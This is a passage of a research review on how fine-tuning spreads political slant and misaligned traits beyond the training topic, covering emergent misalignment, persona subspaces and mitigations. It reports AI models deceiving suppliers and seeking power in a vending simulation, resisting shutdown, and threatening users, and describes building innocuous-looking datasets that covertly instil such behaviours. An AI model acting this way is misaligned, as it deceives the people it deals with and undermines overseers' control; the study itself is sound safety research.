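The training moved the models to the right or left as intended. GPT-4 periodically scored their answers from 0 (left) to 20 (right), and the right-leaning Llama's scores approached 20. The models' positions on the Political Compass Test also moved as intended. The researchers published these shifts as charts, so their exact size is hard to state. The answers GPT-4 scored were responses to blunt questions about the model's ideology or its opinion of Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the Republican Party, which are close to the topics of the training posts.

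Agiza and colleagues also tried training on unstructured text, and report that it was less efficient at producing the intended political shift. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two formats, and it agrees with the earlier finding that conversations spread a slant further than documents did. But it may overstate the effect of format, because the instruction data had also been filtered for quality and ideology. A fairer comparison would use the filtered posts as plain text. The test also consists of requests for opinions, which suits a model trained to answer requests. A model trained on plain posts may have learned the same slant but shown it mainly when continuing a post.

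The models trained on real posts learned the posters' carelessness along with their politics. When asked whether controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, one version of Llama replied, "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy," which is a reason to disagree. The left-leaning Mistral called itself a libertarian and ended its answer with the stray words "can't afford it". The version of Llama trained on pairs of new answers wrote in complete, orderly sentences, so rewriting the answers improved the prose.

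### From guns to the economy

*PoliTune* tested whether a model had learned a general political leaning. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), by Kai Chen, Kristina Lerman and colleagues at the University of Southern California, used a more demanding test. It trained a model on partisan answers to questions about one topic, then tested it on others, using six topics in all.

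The table gives the share of right-leaning answers from Llama 2 7B after training on partisan answers about guns or the economy.

| Questions about | Left-leaning gun data | Right-leaning gun data | Left-leaning economic data | Right-leaning economic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.1% | 88.3% | 10.9% | 67.7% |
| The economy | 0.7% | 55.2% | 0.0% | 90.3% |
| Immigration | 9.0% | 38.8% | 8.2% | 49.6% |
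| Race | 0.9% | 31.1% | 0.9% | 53.7% |
| Science | 0.6% | 21.9% | 0.9% | 36.2% |
| Gender | 0.9% | 17.6% | 1.0% | 35.6% |

Training the model on right-leaning answers about guns also affected its answers on other topics, so a developer who wanted conservative answers only about guns would not have got them. More than half of this model's answers about the economy leaned right. Averaged over the five topics outside its training data, 33% of its answers leaned right, compared with 2% for the copy trained on left-leaning gun answers. For the copies trained on right-leaning and left-leaning answers about the economy, the averages were 49% and 4%, respectively.

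The spread was uneven, though. After training on right-leaning gun data, the model still gave left-leaning answers to 52% of the questions about gender, and most of its answers about science were neutral. The effects of economic data spread further than those of gun data in every comparison on the four topics that neither set covered. This may be because views on the economy are more central to American party politics than views on guns, but that is a guess based on only one pair of topics.

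Comparing a left-trained copy with a right-trained one can't show how much each kind of training contributed to the gap between them. The left-trained copies gave left-leaning answers to between 65% and 97% of the questions on other topics, but much of that lean could have predated the training. Blumenthal (2024), in the university article *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?*, reports that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both already tended to lean left. A third dataset of neutral answers about guns would have been useful.

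According to Blumenthal, as few as 100 examples could change a model's behaviour, and GPT-3.5 was more susceptible than Llama, so small models are not the only ones at risk. The spread in the table may have required more than 100 examples.

These pairs were openly partisan, while the economics answers that shifted GPT-4.1's views on criminal justice were measured in tone. Together, the two experiments suggest that the spread to other topics doesn't depend on an aggressive tone.

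### Business training and Claude Opus 4.7

A broadly similar side effect appeared in a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports that the previous version, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

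In its brief account, Anthropic says only that it discovered the effect through monitoring and investigating how different training environments affect a model's alignment. It gives no examples from the training data and no figure for how much dishonesty the training added.

Ye and colleagues describe the cause as a "business skill dataset" and count it among datasets with unexpected side effects. Anthropic, however, refers to "training" and "training environments". An environment is usually a simulated task in which a model acts and receives a reward for the result. If Opus 4.7 learned business that way, the data may not have contained dishonest answers to imitate. The model could have learned to deceive because deception earned a better price. That would still be a side effect of narrow training, but a different one from those in the experiments with written answers.

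The behaviour appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. A model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, starting with $500, and has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and set prices. Andon Labs reviewed Opus 4.8's conduct and found no clear cases of the concerning behaviour seen in other recent models, but Opus 4.8 also made less money.

| Final balance | High effort | Maximum effort |
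|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes the loss to two changes in Opus 4.8, which fell for scams more easily and negotiated less well. This suggests that the training had taught useful wariness and harmful dishonesty together, and that removing the data removed some of both. Anthropic was still working on training that would improve business skills without teaching dishonesty.

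Some of the lost money has a more ordinary explanation. According to the testers' post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens at maximum effort as at high effort. It therefore filled its working memory sooner and had to condense its notes more than twice as often, which probably made it forget things. The gap between the two versions was about $2,200 at high effort, compared with nearly $8,000 at maximum effort.

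The same post weakens the case that business training was the sole cause of the dishonesty. It reports deceptive and power-seeking business practices in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as well as in Opus 4.7. Those models may have had similar training, or they may have behaved that way simply because the simulation rewards profit. Comparing two copies of Opus 4.7, one with the business training and one without, would give the best evidence. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 gives much weaker evidence, because Anthropic changed other things between the versions.

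It's also unclear how far the dishonesty spread. Running a vending business is close to what the training covered, so lying to a supplier could be ordinary in-domain behaviour. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 in other settings too, such as reporting flaws in code, but the removal of the business training may not be the reason.

Removing the data may also have had a side effect. Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a web page, contains hidden instructions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, strongly suspects that this happened because Anthropic had stopped training the model to deal with adversarial agents. Anthropic doesn't make that connection in its account of the removal, but the explanation would fit the model's new vulnerability to scams.

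The trade-off between profit and honesty reappeared in a later model. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. New business training could have caused this, or a more capable model may be better at finding profitable ways to cheat.

### Searching for side effects

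Anthropic discovered one unwanted effect in a product. Ye and colleagues at the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, deliberately searched for such effects. They assembled 6,575 instruction datasets that produce them, each with about 150 requests and answers. They targeted eight behaviours, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting distressed and speaking as if in the nineteenth century.

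The researchers set three criteria for a dataset. Training on it should make the behaviour more common, as judged by an LLM from the trained model's answers. It should look like ordinary training data, according to another judge that compares datasets in pairs. And its effect should be surprising, meaning that other language models fail to predict it from the data.

The final selection strictly required only the first criterion. The other two are scores published with each dataset, so some of the 6,575 datasets look less ordinary than others. In one, for example, some answers are unrelated to the requests.

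The search used four methods:

- In an evolutionary search, a language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets, and the most successful descriptions became the starting point for new ones.
- A second model learned through rewards to rewrite real training answers so that they would produce the behaviour.
- A teacher model, told to hold a certain trait, answered unrelated requests, and a filter removed any answer that hinted at the trait.
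- The last method only selected existing examples from a real dataset, without changing a word.

The researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B on every candidate dataset. Of 9,119 candidates, 72% still met the first criterion when a stronger judge rescored the answers. One of the successful datasets consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress and looks as natural as a sample of Tulu 3, a real training dataset. After training on it, the model apologized repeatedly when criticized.

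Many of the effects carried over to other models. The researchers trained five more, with 1 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the datasets produced the intended behaviour in all five. For the nineteenth-century persona, the figure was 85%. Surprising datasets were less reliable. 53% worked in all five models when none of three AI auditors had guessed the effect, compared with 84% when the auditors had guessed correctly.

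The first criterion has no control set, so some of the increases could come from fine-tuning in general. Resisting shutdown is the clearest case, because 67% of the datasets in a later human study produced it, although the researchers had chosen only an eighth of them for that behaviour. The researchers think training made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with disclaimers or standard refusals. That sounds more like a loss of refusal training than a new wish to survive.

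### Can anyone predict the effect?

In the human study, 25 machine-learning researchers read datasets from the collection and predicted which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. They saw ten examples by default and could look at all 150. Four failed a check with an obvious answer, and the remaining 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets.

They were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50%, because most datasets produced several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, was right in 86%.

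| Correct answer | Guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset produced | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour the search had aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The first row overstates how well both GPT-5.6 Sol and the researchers did. Always answering "resisting shutdown", without reading any data, would have been right for about 67% of the datasets, which is higher than the researchers' score. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually gave this answer, which accounted for most of its other correct predictions. The stricter second row is better evidence of an ability to read the data, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did far better than the researchers on it.

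The human participants' accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they had some idea of when they were guessing. They beat chance by only 5 points on the datasets where all three AI auditors had failed, compared with 24 points where all three had succeeded. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, contradicting its own chart.) Participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each prediction, so a developer with a day to study one dataset might do better.

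A real developer, however, wouldn't have a list of eight behaviours to choose from. In another version of the test, a language model read each dataset and suggested four possible side effects without a list. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched the intended behaviour. An AI auditor could be a useful first check on instruction data, but training a small model and testing it would catch effects that the auditor misses.

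None of these percentages indicates how often ordinary instruction data has side effects, because the search kept the datasets that worked and, in its evolutionary version, favoured those that fooled its judges. Even with this selection, the behaviours were often uncommon after training, and some datasets did not produce them again when the researchers repeated the training.

The method that only selected existing examples comes closest to ordinary data. It produced one dataset for each of the eight behaviours, and four passed. So a subset of unaltered training examples can have an unwanted effect, at least when someone picks the examples to produce it. To estimate how often this happens by accident, researchers would have to draw random subsets of a dataset such as Tulu 3, train a copy of the same model on each, and compare the copies.

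## Why attitudes spread, and what limits them

Machine-learning researchers who read a dataset often failed to predict how training on it would change a model. A tested explanation of why traits spread from one subject to another would make such predictions easier. The most developed explanation is that the model learns what kind of person writes the training text, then answers other questions as that person would. A rival explanation is that training damages the model's ability to keep different characters separate. Both have some experimental support from 2026.

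### Inferring the author

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Chatbot users are in effect talking to that character. Fine-tuning could therefore change which character the model plays.

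Training only rewards predicting the next token, but information about what kind of person wrote a text improves those predictions. A model that represents the author of the Denver reply as a sneering opponent of government will give higher probabilities to both "morons" and "shut them all down". Each post in a corpus changes the weights slightly differently. Changes specific to one post's details tend to cancel out, while changes towards a certain kind of author recur across posts and add up. If the model uses the same internal representation of the writer's character when it helps with a cover letter, the change will show there too.

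A toy calculation shows how weak evidence accumulates. Suppose the odds that the author is hostile start at 1 to 99, and each document is 1.2 times likelier to come from a hostile author than from an ordinary one. If the documents are independent, then after *n* of them:

odds of a hostile author = (1 / 99) × 1.2ⁿ

| Documents | Odds (hostile to ordinary) | Probability of a hostile author |
|---|---|---|
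| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 25 | about even | 49% |
| 50 | 92 to 1 | 99% |

One document raises the probability only from 1.0% to 1.2%, but fifty of them together raise it to near certainty. This is how a list of bird names or 200 measured paragraphs on tax could change a model a lot, even though a person reading any one example would probably see nothing wrong.

The same calculation may explain why context matters. In the original 2025 experiment on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues found that most of the effect disappeared when users requested the insecure code for a security course. An ordinary programmer would also write insecure code if a teacher asked for it, so in that context the code is only weak evidence of bad character. If the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.02, fifty examples leave the odds at about 1 to 37.

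### What the calculation leaves out

Fifty posts from one forum aren't independent, because some come from the same person or the same argument. If they carry only as much information as ten independent posts, the odds are still 1 to 16 against a hostile author. These odds also assume a single author who is either hostile or ordinary, while a real forum has thousands of authors.

Training adjusts a model's weights rather than calculating the odds of who wrote the text. The size of the change depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, so a second pass over the same fifty documents changes the model further even though it adds no evidence about their authorship.

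The largest gap in this argument is the step from identifying the author to becoming like the author. The odds concern only who wrote the fifty documents. A model could learn that posters on one board are hostile and still answer everyone else politely, much as a base model can continue both a sermon and a ransom note. Leakage requires a change in the model's default character. A /pol/ thread has post numbers and other formatting that could help a model separate the board's voice from its usual one. Question-answer pairs look just like the assistant's normal work, which may be one reason they seem to spread a slant further than documents do.

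### Removing a persona during training

Nadaf (2026) tested the inferred-author account on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. This model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which passes on 5,120 numbers for every token. A direction is a pattern in those numbers, and a subspace is a set of directions taken together.

Nadaf, an independent researcher, had the unmodified model process the same answer twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The answer's wording was identical, so any difference in internal activity had to come from the description. Nadaf kept the four strongest directions of this difference for each of four unrelated subjects, including medicine, finance and code. The subspaces they formed overlapped 657 times as much as random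 ones would, so the model represents a reckless adviser in a similar way across these subjects.

The next step was to fine-tune the model on harmful advice while removing this shared persona subspace from its internal activity throughout training.

| Removed during training | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% |
| The persona subspace | 0.0% |
| A random subspace of the same size | 27.5% |

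Adding the subspace to a model that had never been fine-tuned had the opposite effect. As Nadaf increased the strength, the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4%, while a random direction of equal strength produced none. Together, the two results are much better evidence than a correlation between internal activity and bad answers.

But removing the subspace also eliminated the behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The model's score for giving harmful advice on the training subject fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Giving reckless medical advice may be part of a generally reckless persona, in which case the two can't be separated. Or the removal may have left the model unable to represent bad characters at all, a possibility Nadaf didn't test. The score for the trained behaviour and the misalignment rate came from the same alignment ratings, so a general rise in those ratings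 would lower both.

If a developer wants a model to learn a forum's slang without its contempt, a method that prevents the contempt by blocking everything the model would learn from the forum is no better than not training on it.

Some of Nadaf's other results fit the inferred-author account less well. This model didn't reproduce the finding about the security course. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and copies trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in a more sensitive measurement of how the first training step would change the probabilities of prepared answers. Even there, the difference was only about 7% as large as the change common to both versions.

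Nadaf also compared harmful and harmless data spread over four subjects. The harmful mixture raised the log probability of prepared misaligned answers by 128.2, and the harmless one raised it by 115.2. Most of the increase therefore came from fine-tuning of any kind, similar to how neutral text moved political scores. Yet the model trained on harmful data gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the other, so changes in the probability of a prepared answer can poorly predict what a model will write.

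Nadaf argues that harmful data does more damage when it covers more subjects, which makes sense if bad conduct in four fields reveals more about an author than bad conduct in one. The claim depends on those log probabilities. In the answers themselves, the four-subject model's rate of 26.9% wasn't reliably above the 15.4% average for models trained on one subject. If the claim is right, a forum whose users are hostile about everything should be riskier to train on than one whose users are hostile only about football.

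Nadaf extracted a second subspace from differences in style, such as formal versus casual, and it overlapped the persona subspace by 0.18 on a scale where 1 means identical. The model therefore represents persona and style mostly separately, but a change in style could still change the persona somewhat.

### Do the characters break down?

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training damages a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them consistent, which they call persona-model collapse. If they are right, the training mainly weakens the model's ability to maintain its intended character, rather than giving it a villainous one.

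To test this, they asked models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values ten times in each role. They did this with GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models, comparing each model's answers before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on insecure code and after fine-tuning on secure code. Secure code is the control because it involves the same kind of task without the harm.

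After training on insecure code, the models chose the extremes of the rating scale more often. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same character. Measured consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of this instability isn't specific to harmful data. Large reversals distinguish the two kinds of training better. After insecure code, GPT-4o's ratings varied by at least four points on a five-point range for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with two after secure code.

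General damage to the models doesn't easily explain this. None of the four models lost detectable accuracy on a general knowledge test, and all three versions of GPT-4o scored perfectly on a simple task with the same answer format.

Costa and Vicente also looked at the internal activity of the smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, as it prepared to play 1,000 characters. In the final layer, the characters varied along 10.5% fewer effective directions after training on insecure code than before. The drop after secure code was about seven points smaller. Averaged over all 94 layers, though, the two drops differed by only half a point, and each kind of code had only one training run. "Collapse" also seems a strong word, since the characters' average answers moved further apart in all four models.

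The moral scores are the paper's strongest evidence against a simple switch to a dark character. An unmodified model scores lower on care and fairness when it plays a toxic character, but most of the models trained on insecure code still scored high on both, and on nearly everything else.

Both explanations can be true at once, as Costa and Vicente say. A model may shift towards a darker character and also play every character less consistently. Each explanation fits different results from other experiments. GPT-4.1 gave nineteenth-century answers after training on bird names, which looks like a new, loosely defined character. The sports-team models gave contradictory reasons for their own answers, which looks more like a loss of consistency. So does part of the change in the right-leaning economics model, which became more extreme in reply to both hard-right and hard-left prompts.

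### How predictable is the spread?

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked how far a trait spreads rather than why. They trained five instruct models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, to give unsafe advice or flatter the user, varying settings such as the learning rate, the amount of data and the number of passes over it. For each trained model, they measured how often the trait appeared on the training subject and on other subjects.

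The two rates followed a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It maps 50% to 0, 90% to about 1.28 and 10% to about −1.28. The slope β measures how quickly the trait spreads as the model learns it, and α sets the level.

Models from different families fell on roughly the same line for a given pair of subjects, such as medical advice and do-it-yourself advice. To test whether this pattern held for unseen models, the researchers predicted each model's results from those of the others. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. Among the exceptions, one model trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

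Changing the learning rate, the training time or the penalty on large weights had little effect on how far the trait spread relative to how much of it the model learned. Gentler settings reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the trait. Lowering the learning rate had the same drawback in the brain-rot experiment.

A regular line could come from a shared representation of the author or from damage that grows steadily with training, so it doesn't show what causes the spread. Whatever the cause, a developer could measure a few early versions of a model and use the line to estimate how far the trait will spread in later ones. For example, someone training on forum text could compare the share of hostile replies in forum threads with the share in replies to ordinary requests.

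All three studies trained instruct models on requests paired with answers, mostly harmful advice or insecure code. None used unedited text from a forum, a newspaper or a collection of tweets, so applying their results to a domain corpus is an extrapolation. Raw text mixes many authors, and continued pretraining rewards a model for writing their posts, not for answering as the assistant. It would be informative to repeat Nadaf's removal experiment on /pol/ threads, with polite rewrites of the same threads as the control.

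### Freezing political neurons

InhibitFT is meant to stop political opinions from spreading to other topics by protecting part of the model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, applied it to four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Their data were partisan question-answer pairs on six topics from the same University of Southern California project that found opinions on guns spread to opinions on the economy.

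The method works in three steps:

1. For each topic, train one copy of the model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning answers.
2. Find the neurons, or small processing units, whose activity differs most between the two copies. Those that stand out on all six topics are "general political neurons".
3. Fine-tune the original model on the topic of interest, but freeze the weights of the general political neurons.

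The frozen neurons make up about 4% of the total. Roughly another 0.65% stand out only on particular topics, and training can still change those.

To measure the spread, the researchers scored each model's stance from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and calculated the root-mean-square change across the five topics outside the training data. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on right-leaning answers.

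| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | InhibitFT | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Zhang and colleagues report that InhibitFT reduces the spread by 20% on average. For this model, that figure is an absolute drop of about 0.21 on the stance scale, from 0.63 to 0.42, which is a reduction of a third. In the other three models, the table averages imply reductions of 35% to 40%. The method therefore works better than the reported 20% suggests, though most of the spread remains. The reduction also varies by topic, from half for crime to less than a tenth for science. Freezing random neurons didn't help, which is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters.

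When the researchers froze more neurons by loosening the threshold from 5% to 25%, the method worked less well, and the spread from crime rose from 0.43 to 0.70. They say the looser threshold separates the two kinds of neuron less precisely. But the larger set should still include the original neurons, so the model must have been able to learn a general slant elsewhere. Other attempts to block a trait have had the same problem. According to Nadaf, earlier researchers penalised a trait's direction during training, and the model came to represent the trait along other directions instead.

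The test may also exaggerate political slant in all the models, because they were told to give an answer "reflecting a leaning perspective" and the judge could only choose left or right. The evidence that InhibitFT does no harm comes from scores for grammar and relevance, not from tests of knowledge or reasoning.

The main obstacle to using this method on raw text is finding the neurons. This requires matching left-leaning and right-leaning answers on several topics, and comparing them takes twelve trained copies of the model. A developer could find the neurons with such pairs and then freeze them while training on a newspaper archive, but Zhang and colleagues tested only question-answer data. The method also doesn't address tone, so a developer would have to look for "hostility neurons" in the same way.

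### Training only the later layers

Mukherjee and colleagues found one choice that did change the slope of the line for unsafe advice, which was which layers to train. When they trained only three consecutive layers at a time, the last three gave a lower slope than the first three for all ten pairs of subjects. For the pair of medical and do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three.

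A lower slope doesn't always mean less spread. In this invented example, both lines have α = −0.8.

| Rate on the training subject | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.6 | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 90% | 49% | 34% |

The lower slope helps only when the model has learned the trait well, and the researchers attach the same condition to their claim that training later layers reduces spread. Later-layer training suits a developer who wants a strong effect in one field. It's less obviously useful for someone who wants the model to learn a subject but pick up very little of its writers' attitudes.

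Later-layer training made almost no difference to flattery, which spread to other subjects nearly one for one whichever layers the researchers trained. A forum's voice, learned from raw text, may spread as easily because it is also a way of treating people. Political slant could spread too, since Zhang and colleagues found most of the political neurons in the topmost layers of their models, which later-layer training can still change. Neither paper tested later-layer training on political data, so this is only a reason for caution.

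### Screening the text beforehand

Changing the training data avoids having to restrict the model. But people and models that read the data miss many side effects of training on it, and mixing in generic data can leave a slant that reappears in the right context. Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that each go with one trait, such as flattery or hostility, offer a way to look for traits that a reader might miss. In 2025 work by Chen, Arditi and others, cited by Mukherjee and colleagues, shifts towards such a direction predicted changes in behaviour.

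To screen a corpus, a developer could run each document through the model before training and measure how strongly the activity points in that direction:

score = average strength on the document − average strength on comparison text

With instruction data, the developer can compare each response with the model's own answer to the same request. Raw text has no request, so the developer would need a control set, such as posts on the same subject from a calmer forum. The highest-scoring documents are candidates for removal or rewriting.

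The angry reply about Denver would presumably score high for hostility, but the bird names wouldn't, and a developer would have no reason to screen them for a nineteenth-century persona without already suspecting one. Persona vectors can therefore screen only for traits that a developer thinks of in advance. The hand-picked test questions in the economics experiment have the same limit.

A result from Nadaf also suggests that scores from very different kinds of text aren't comparable. Nadaf used a different measurement with a similar purpose: how far the first training step on each dataset would push the model towards misaligned answers. Harmless chat pushed it further than insecure code did, and insecure code that no longer matched its requests pushed it further still. A screen that ranked those datasets by this measurement would have thrown out the harmless chat before the original insecure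 code. The measurement was informative only when Nadaf compared the same code under two descriptions, so a control set seems as necessary for screening data as for testing a trained model.

### Labelling the source

If models do infer an author, a developer could also supply a different explanation for the hostility. Nadaf prefaced the harmful examples with a statement that made the bad behaviour unsurprising. This reduced how far the first training step moved the model towards misaligned answers, and a scrambled statement of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. But Nadaf didn't check the finished models. For a domain corpus, the equivalent might be a line above each thread identifying it as coming from an anonymous political board.

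Labels have had mixed results in initial pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an existing method that marks each text as toxic or non-toxic and later prompts the model with the non-toxic label. On one set of prompts, the model's writing had an average toxicity of 19.0 out of 100, compared with 41.4 for an ordinary model trained on clean web pages. On another set, the scores were nearly the same, at 30.1 and 31.2.

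A label may also confine the problem to certain prompts without removing it. If a model learns to be hostile only after a certain heading, a user who happens to write something similar could trigger the hostility. The fish recipes and the insecure code in Python strings had this kind of effect.

### Is it better to leave some 4chan text in?

The finding that some 4chan text makes a model easier to detoxify comes from the main experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Li and colleagues trained a series of models with 1 billion weights from scratch, all on the same 20 billion or so tokens of clean web text. For some models, they added posts from the /pol/ archive, up to 25% of the mixture. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

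They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The most effective was steering, which finds the internal activity associated with toxicity and shifts it away from toxic text as the model writes. The toxicity scores below come from Perspective API and run from 0 to 100. The loss is measured on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means the model predicts that text less well.

| Treatment | Clean text: toxicity | Clean text: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
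|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. With strong steering, its toxicity was only 2.6, compared with 19.8 for the strongly steered clean model, but it also became noticeably worse at predicting text. The weak setting is more impressive because it brought the 4chan model's toxicity down to 16.3, still below that of the strongly steered clean model, with much less damage to its predictions.

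The researchers suggest that a model trained on few examples of toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts. More examples make the representation more distinct, so steering can suppress toxicity with little effect on anything else. A simple classifier detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the 4chan-trained models, which supports this explanation. The benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan data and then shrank.

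These results don't justify fine-tuning a finished model on 4chan. In the experiment, /pol/ posts made up a tenth of an otherwise clean mixture, and the model trained on both throughout. GPT-4chan trained on the board alone, at the end of its training. On the inferred-author account, the mixture may teach a model to recognise hostile writers among many others, while fine-tuning only on their posts makes them the default.

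The benefit also requires a later treatment, and its size depends on which one is used. Supervised fine-tuning, here meaning instruction tuning, improved the score by less than two points compared with the clean model. A hobbyist who trains on forum threads and then adds some polite conversations relies on roughly this treatment. Preference training did much better, and steering better still, but both take extra work, and steering has to stay on whenever the model is in use.

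A steered model could also stop using slurs but keep the board's conspiracy theories and coded hostility. Li and colleagues didn't measure political opinions or persona, and their model was very small.

This result could matter for fine-tuning because a model that has already learned from some 4chan text should give such posts higher probabilities, so later training on a forum would change its weights less. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning both original models, the clean one and the one with 10% 4chan text, on the same forum threads and comparing how hostile each becomes when someone asks for help with a cover letter.
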